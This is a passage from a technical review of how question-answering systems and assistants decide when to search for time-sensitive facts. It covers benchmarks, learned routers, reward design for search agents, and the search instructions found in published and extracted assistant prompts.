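The labels limit how high a meaningful score can be, so 52% may be better than it looks. The students matched the exact class for only 76% of questions, and when adjacent classes also counted as correct, they scored 81%, no better than Qwen. The comparison is rough because the students saw contexts and judged a balanced sample, but it suggests that the more lenient score has little room left to show real improvement. The results also include no baseline that always picks the same class, so it is unclear how much of the 79–81% a model could get without reading the question.

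Adding the context helped more on non-stationary questions. Gemma's accuracy with examples rose from 41.5% to 49.4% on non-stationary questions and from 56.1% to 56.4% on stationary ones. The paper concludes that context often makes models worse on stationary questions. Its accuracy figures give only limited support for this, since context raised accuracy on stationary questions in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

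In the hardest test, Gemma saw each non-stationary question twice, each time in a context that called for a different class. With examples in the prompt, it was right 46.7% of the time in one context and 45.1% in the other, but it got both right for only 14.8% of questions.

If success in one context had no bearing on success in the other, Gemma would have got both right about

0.467 × 0.451 ≈ 21%

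of the time. The actual figure is lower, which is what one would expect if the model often gave the same class in both contexts and was therefore right in only one. This is better evidence than the 52% that models adjust poorly to circumstances. But the labels are partly responsible for the low score here too, because both labels in a pair have to be right, and Llama alone checked that each context fits its label.

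The study provides little evidence about the best current systems because it did not test the three commercial models that voted on stationarity, or a classifier trained for the task, as EG-E5 was for evergreen questions. It also included no searches, so the results don't show whether predicting one of twelve classes leads to better retrieval decisions than simply labeling questions as evergreen or not.

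### TempoRAG's learned router

*Adaptive Temporal Retrieval for Time-Sensitive Question Answering* (Agarwal, Kumar and Kumar, 2026) connects a question classifier to retrieval. Its system, TempoRAG, uses a router to classify questions by whether they need a search and whether they concern the present, the past or no particular time. The time category then determines which document dates the system favors.

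The original router skips a search only if a classifier predicts that the search is unnecessary and the question contains an item from a hand-written list, such as "2 + 2" or "H2O". The researchers wanted to replace the list with a learned router. They trained the first version on about 80,000 questions labelled using simple text patterns, and it agreed with those labels almost perfectly, scoring 0.997 out of 1. But it skipped searches for 26 of 77 test questions and got 16 answers wrong that the hand-written rules had got right.

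Like UAR's classifier, this router had learned superficial features of its training questions. To fix this, the researchers had a language model relabel the questions by meaning and added pairs of questions that differ in a single cue, such as a year or the word "currently". They also added a rule that a question naming a past year is historical, because the language model had labelled many such questions as current. They tested the original and revised routers on 36 questions written to expose reliance on cue words. The table shows how many questions each router assigned to the right time category.

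| Type of question | First version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| No particular time, but contains a year or a word such as "today" | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| About the present, without a cue word | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| About the past, without a year | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Contains a year that does matter | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The retrained router and the hand-written rules got the same number of answers right on the 770 questions in the main tests. This shows little about whether skipping searches is useful, because the retrained router skipped only seven, all for arithmetic or unit conversions. All 693 questions in the two larger test sets needed a search to be answered correctly. Switching off the original router and always searching also gave the same accuracy.

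TempoRAG could hardly have gained from skipping retrieval anyway. Its reader copies answers from retrieved passages and has no parametric knowledge, apart from a few fixed replies to trivia questions. For almost any question, k is therefore zero, and under the search rule the system should search whenever the search is worth the resources it uses. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this and note that they revised the router after seeing its errors on the test questions, so the tie may somewhat overstate the router's performance.

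### How precise the estimate needs to be

Whether the remaining errors matter depends on what the system uses the estimate for. To decide whether to search, it doesn't need to choose among twelve classes. It only needs to know whether the mean time between changes, T, is shorter than a threshold. Rearranging the search rule gives that threshold for a memory of age a:

T = a / ln(k / (r − c)).

The table uses the earlier values for the finance minister, with k at 0.95 and r at 0.92. It compares a search that carries a low penalty with one whose penalty is ten times as high, for example because the user is waiting for a slow system.

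| Age of the model's memory | Search if T is below, with c = 0.02 | Search if T is below, with c = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.1 years | 7 months |
| 6 months | 9 years | 1.8 years |
| 1 year | 18 years | 3.6 years |
| 2 years | 37 years | 7 years |

In every row, RecencyQA's eight fastest classes, from an hour to a few months, call for a search. A model that confuses "a day" with "a week" therefore still makes the right decision, although RecencyQA counts its label as wrong. The errors that change the decision mostly involve "a year", "a few years" and "many years". Piryani and colleagues do not separately report accuracy at the boundary where the decision changes.

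When the penalty for searching is small and the model's knowledge is about a year old, the threshold of 18 years is close to the 20 to 30 years that EverGreenQA's linguists used to define an established fact. An evergreen label is then nearly as useful for this decision as an exact estimate of T. For a newer model, relying on the label leads to some unnecessary searches, but they lower the expected score only slightly. Even on the day of the cutoff, searching for the finance minister would lower it only from 0.95 to 0.90.

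Separating answers that change from answers that don't is nearly a solved problem for operators with cheap, reliable search. EG-E5 does it with a weighted F1 of about 0.9, and its more common error is the less harmful one. A system still needs to combine the label with an estimate of k.

Finer estimates of how soon a fact will change become valuable when the penalty for searching, c, is high. If a fact changes every ten years on average and a model's knowledge is six months old, the model's memory is right about 90% of the time. With c at 0.20, a system that searched because the fact can change would score 0.72, which is 0.18 less than it would score by answering from memory.

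They also matter after a search, when the system has to judge whether the evidence is recent enough. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing forecasting systems, uses hand-written rules for this. A question about the number of posts in a particular week needs evidence from roughly the last two weeks, and a question about whether a figure will reach some level by a given date needs evidence from about the last month. For a question about whether a company will announce a product, older background articles can be enough. If a question needs recent evidence and the search finds none, the evidence is insufficient under these rules, however many older articles there are. The distinction between a day and a month therefore matters for judging evidence, although it makes no difference to whether the system searches.

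Adjusting T to circumstances remains an unsolved problem. For a question about the finance minister, a cheap search becomes worthwhile 2.6 months after the cutoff if the government is stable and T is four years, but ten days after it if the coalition is collapsing and T falls to six months. In RecencyQA's tests, Gemma rarely gave the right class in both contexts, even though it was told the circumstances. In actual use, the crisis may have begun after the cutoff, so the model would need current information to know that T had fallen.

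A system could get some of that information without a full search. For example, a count of recent news stories about the ministry, in the manner of Yahoo's classifier, could reveal a crisis. Neither RecencyQA nor TempoRAG tested such signals.

A convincing test would use a model with useful memory, include both facts that have changed since its cutoff and facts that have not, and compare selective searching with always searching. UAR's test on FreshQA comes closest among these studies. In that test, always searching was more accurate by 5.6 points with the smaller Llama 2 model and 6.6 points with the larger one.

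## How trained search agents and deployed assistants decide

A classifier such as EG-E5 decides for the model whether to retrieve, while in agentic RAG the model decides by either writing a search query or answering directly. Developers can influence that choice by training the model on tasks where searching helps, or by putting instructions about searching in its system prompt.

### Learning to search from the final answer

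In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, used this to teach search to Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt tells the model to search if it lacks some knowledge and to answer directly if it doesn't. Each attempt is a loop:

1. The model writes out its reasoning.
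2. It writes either a search query or a final answer, between markers that the system recognises.
3. After a query, the system adds the top three passages to the text, and the model goes back to step 1.
4. The attempt ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Nobody labels which questions need a search or what a good query looks like. Training skips the retrieved passages when it adjusts the weights, because the model did not write them. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% across seven benchmarks when the passages were skipped and 34.3% when they were included. Ordinary RAG scored 30.4%, and a model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine scored 27.6%.

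The model also searched more often as training went on. The arithmetic of GRPO, one of the two training algorithms that Jin and colleagues tried, helps to explain why. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same question and gives each an advantage

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

where R is the attempt's own reward. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose a group has four attempts, two with one search each and two with none. The table shows the advantage of the attempts that searched, with the reward on the answer alone and with 0.1 subtracted for each search.

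| Outcome of the four attempts | Answer-only reward | Penalty of 0.1 per search |
|---|---|---|
| All four are right | 0 | −1 |
| Only those that searched are right | +1 | +1 |
| All four are wrong | 0 | −1 |

With the answer-only reward, training discourages an unnecessary search only if it makes the answer wrong. The penalty discourages unnecessary searches in the first row, but it also discourages searching on questions the model always gets wrong, where the model may most need to learn how to search. A smaller penalty would not help in those two rows, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the penalty's size.

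### What a penalty per search changes

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, observed both effects. With an answer-only reward, attempts without a search had almost disappeared by training step 50. Later in training, about half of all searches came after the model already had enough evidence. A fixed penalty per search sharply reduced the number of searches, but accuracy was lower than with the answer-only reward, and training collapsed around step 250.

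Their own method, SAAS, applies the penalty selectively. For each training question, the model makes some attempts without search and others with it. If at least two attempts without search are right, SAAS treats the question as known and penalises every search. If no attempt without search is right but some with search are, it penalises only searches beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer. It applies no penalty in other cases. It also never penalises a wrong or partly right answer, so the model can't gain by guessing instead of searching.

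The penalty starts only once accuracy has stopped improving. Applying it from the beginning lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. The system also has to keep rechecking which questions the model can answer without search, because their share rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

The next table compares SAAS with two other ways of training the 7-billion-parameter model. HiPRAG rewards or penalises individual search steps. A language model judged the answers, so the scores differ from the exact-match scores above.

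| Method | Accuracy | Searches per question | Searched although the model knew the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.9% | 1.25 | 82.8% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 100.0% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 45.9% |

HiPRAG was right slightly more often than SAAS but made 1.22 more searches per question, so each extra search added less than one percentage point of accuracy on average. Under the search rule, HiPRAG is better only if c is below about 0.009. With c at 0.02, SAAS scores 0.468 and HiPRAG 0.454.

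Some developers reward extra searching instead. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists ReZero, which rewards the model for retrying a search, and Pangu DeepDiver, which rewards extra search calls. Whether a trained agent searches too much or too little therefore depends heavily on how its developers designed the reward.

### Why frozen documents cannot teach recency demand

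Search-R1 and SAAS were both trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the index. The documents and reference answers stayed the same throughout. Such training can teach a model when its memory is weak (k in the search rule) and when a search works well (r), but it includes no examples from which to learn s, the chance that an answer has changed since the cutoff.

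It can even reinforce the wrong behaviour. Suppose the reference answer is the finance minister of 2018. A model that remembers a later minister earns a reward only by searching and copying the old name. If the model remembers the 2018 minister instead, SAAS treats the question as known and penalises searching, no matter how often such posts change hands.

An agent trained with the answer-only reward would probably still search for the current minister, because it searches for almost everything. A selective penalty removes that accidental protection by teaching the agent to skip searches for facts it knows well, such as Silva's name. Tang and colleagues did not test SAAS on facts that had changed, so the size of this risk is unknown.

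In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on Chinese statutes, where the right answer depends on which version of the law was in force. For example, a case from 2010 falls under the 2009 version of Article 74 of the criminal law, and applying the 2023 version reverses the conclusion about probation. Their training data covers 13 versions of the law from 2000 to 2025, and 2,104 of the 3,584 training questions mention a specific year.

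The agent, LegalSearch-R1, can search the web or a local collection of statutes that gives the dates when each article was valid. It learned to include dates in its queries consistently, which other search agents rarely do. It beat the other systems by 57.7% to 80.3% on temporal consistency. Besides the training, the statute search may also have contributed, because it uses a language model to extract the date from a query and then discards articles that were not in force on that date.

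LegalSearch-R1 learned which date to search for, a different skill from deciding whether to search. Its reward does not penalize searching, and most of its questions include the relevant year. A user who asks for the finance minister's name usually gives no year and expects the system to account for the possibility that the answer has changed.

To teach a search agent to recognize when a question needs recent information, a developer would need to mix questions about facts that changed after the model's cutoff with similar questions about facts that did not. The index and the reference answers would have to be current, and the prompt would have to include the date. The gap between the cutoff and that date would also have to vary, because training only on three-month gaps would not teach the agent to search more often when its knowledge is a year old.

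### Teaching small models to search instead of guess

For small models, a developer may be able to avoid deciding when to search. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Search, Do not Guess* that small Qwen3 models search less often than large ones, although they know less. The usual way to improve a small model is distillation, which here means training it to imitate a larger model's successful searches. But the larger model sometimes answers part of a question from memory, and a small model that imitates this has to guess.

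The researchers therefore kept only the examples in which the larger model looked up everything it used, and removed those with phrases such as "I remember". The table gives F1 scores on two sets of multi-step questions and the average number of searches.

| Model | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no further training | 42.3 | 50.6 | 1.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary distillation | 47.9 | 53.2 | 1.89 |
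| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to always search | 57.6 | 70.6 | 2.47 |
| Qwen3-32B, the larger model | 60.3 | 73.1 | 3.02 |

Always searching brought the small model within three points of a model almost 20 times its size. On HotpotQA, the gain was 9.7 points over distillation and 15.3 points over the model without further training. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives 15.3 points as the gain over distillation.

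Liu and colleagues then had the models answer from memory the queries they were most confident about. Doing this for 10% of queries lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 0.6 points and the small always-search model's by 15.0. The second drop is surprisingly large. At 2.47 searches per question, 10% of queries can affect at most a quarter of the questions, so the small model must have lost nearly all of its right answers among them. This may be because its training had discouraged answering from memory. The result still suggests that adding a confidence threshold to a model trained this way is risky.

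A model that always searches does not need to estimate how much a question depends on recent information, but it relies entirely on the search results. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes these results are accurate.

### Pretraining with search from the start

*Search From the Start* introduces search even earlier, while the model is first learning to predict text. An annotating model marks places in ordinary documents where a search could help predict what comes next, such as a name, date or quantity. For each place, it writes a query using only the preceding text, and the system inserts the results into the document. The model being trained then learns to predict the queries and the original text, but not the inserted results.

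The next table compares these models with ordinary models pretrained with about the same amount of computation. The researchers trained both kinds further on many search examples. The scores are percentages of correct answers with search on.

| Parameters | Eight question sets, ordinary model | Eight question sets, search-trained model | FreshQA, ordinary model | FreshQA, search-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
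| 400 million | 22.4 | 26.2 | 19.2 | 20.6 |
| 1.4 billion | 33.1 | 36.0 | 27.2 | 26.2 |
| 3.3 billion | 36.9 | 39.4 | 24.2 | 25.4 |

Early training with search raised the average score on the eight question sets by 2.5 to 3.8 points. The gain was 5.7 to 7.4 points when further training used a more typical mix with fewer search examples. The differences on FreshQA, the benchmark that includes changing facts, were within the margin of error.

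The results don't show how well the model decides whether to search, because the researchers forced the first search for every question. The training data is also a poor guide to which questions need current information, because the annotating model marks facts that are hard to predict, whether or not they change. If a document from 2024 names Silva and the inserted search result names her successor, the model is still trained to write "Silva" next. The filter for search results makes such cases rarer, but it does so by favouring results that share words with the old document.

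### When GPT-4o searched

Companies rarely explain how their assistants decide whether to retrieve, but outsiders can observe when the assistants search. Pletenev and colleagues put 400 questions from their EverGreenQA dataset, half evergreen and half mutable, to GPT-4o through its web interface and recorded whether it searched.

GPT-4o's decisions to search had a correlation of 0.66 with human labels of whether a question was evergreen and 0.77 with the predictions of the EG-E5 classifier. If GPT-4o searched for about half of the questions, these correlations between yes-or-no variables would mean agreement on 83% and 88.5% of them. The uncertainty measures correlated much more weakly with its searches, at 0.20 to 0.36.

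This suggests that GPT-4o's decisions depended on whether an answer can change, but its confidence may also have mattered. The uncertainty measures appear to come from the 11 open models in the researchers' other tests, and GPT-4o may have been unsure about different questions. Mutable questions may differ from evergreen ones in other ways, such as containing the word "current". The test also did not measure whether searching improved the answers.

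### Google's adjustable threshold

In 2024, Google let developers control when its Gemini 1.5 models searched the web, through a setting called dynamic retrieval. The system gave each prompt a score from 0 to 1 for how much it would benefit from a Google search. It searched if the score reached a threshold, which was 0.3 unless the developer changed it. In Google's examples, a request for a poem about peonies scored 0.13 and a question about the winner of the latest Formula 1 race scored 0.97.

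A request for an Asian-inspired guacamole recipe scored 0.55, which would have triggered a search at the default threshold, although recipes rarely go out of date. The score evidently measured how useful a search would be in general, not just the need for recent information. The threshold worked much like c in the search rule. Developers could raise it if searches were slow or expensive, or set it to 0 to search every time if accuracy mattered most.

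Starting with Gemini 2.0, Google replaced this setting with a search tool that the model calls when it decides a search would be useful. The model can now write several queries and respond to the results, but developers have to describe in words how readily it should search instead of adjusting a number.

### Claude's instructions, published and extracted

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its apps. In the prompt for Fable 5.1, Anthropic instructs the model to give a warning and point to web search when users ask about current officeholders. In the May 2025 prompt for Claude 4, it gave the cutoff as the end of January 2025 and instructed the model to answer as a well-informed person would have at that time.

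Anthropic's published prompts leave out the instructions for tools, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in May 2025. Outsiders know about Claude's search instructions only from leaks and from users who got the model to repeat them. A model can make mistakes when it repeats its instructions, so the details are uncertain.

A copy that circulated in May 2025 sorted questions largely by how fast the information changes:

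- If a fact rarely changes and Claude knows it well, it should answer without searching.
- If a fact changes every year or more slowly, such as a country's population, it should answer from memory and offer to search.
- If a fact changes daily or monthly, or the question contains a word such as "current" or "latest", it should search at once.
- If the question contains a name or term that Claude does not know, it should also search.

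This is a simple estimate of recency demand in a deployed product, with an extra rule for missing knowledge. It is weakest on the second group. The assistant searches when asked "Who is the current finance minister?", but when asked "Who is the finance minister?" it could answer "Silva" and offer to look it up.

The leaked text makes an exception for slowly changing facts that have probably changed since the cutoff. If "probably" means a chance above 50%, and ministers on average change every four years, the exception applies to a question about a minister only after 4 × ln 2 ≈ 2.8 years, whereas under the search rule, with the values used earlier, a search is worthwhile after 2.6 months.

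A prompt that users extracted in April 2026 gives Claude a much simpler rule, which is to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, no matter how confident it is. Claude would therefore look up the finance minister with either wording of the question. The rule also avoids the main weakness of confidence-based methods.

### ChatGPT's reasons to search

OpenAI's public descriptions are less detailed. When it launched ChatGPT search in October 2024, the company said that ChatGPT would decide whether to search based on the question, and that users could also start a search themselves. According to its 2025 developer documentation, the model also decided whether to search unless the developer required it to.

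Copies of ChatGPT's instructions that users extracted in 2025 list four reasons to search: local information, freshness, obscure subjects and accuracy. The accuracy reason, which the Claude rules described above lack, applies when a small mistake or an outdated fact would have serious consequences. The freshness reason applies when the model would otherwise refuse to answer because its knowledge might be out of date. That wording is risky because a model that would confidently answer "Silva" would not refuse, so the rule might not trigger a search. These copies are as uncertain as those of Claude's prompts, and OpenAI may have changed its instructions since.

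### What a blanket rule leaves to judgment

Taken literally, the April 2026 rule makes Claude search even for capital cities. With the earlier values and a model whose knowledge is a year old, searching lowers the expected score by about 0.027 on a question about a capital and raises it by about 0.16 on a question about a finance minister. The rule therefore raises the expected score overall unless users ask about stable facts, such as capitals, more than about six times as often as they ask about changeable ones, such as ministers (0.16 / 0.027 ≈ 5.9).

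The model still has to recognise when a question concerns the present. "Who was the minister's predecessor?" is such a question, because the answer depends on who holds the post now. "Who was finance minister in 2024?" is not, although a search might still help. TempoRAG, by Agarwal and colleagues, handles dates with hand-written rules that assign no target date to phrases such as "the predecessor" or "last year".

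Many requests depend on a current fact that the user doesn't ask for. For example, a letter to the finance minister needs the current minister's name. Llama 3.1's outdated answer about blood lead levels came from a similarly indirect question. A model that treats such requests as writing or advice may never apply the rule.

The rule doesn't specify when the model should stop searching or how recent the evidence must be. If the first result is the 2024 profile of Silva, the model can follow the rule with a single search and still give the wrong name. The rule also needs an exception for questions that no search can answer, since Xie and colleagues found that searching made models more likely to answer those anyway.

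These prompts apply only in the companies' own apps. Developers who build on the same models write their own instructions, so a model that always searches for the finance minister's name in one product may answer from memory in another.
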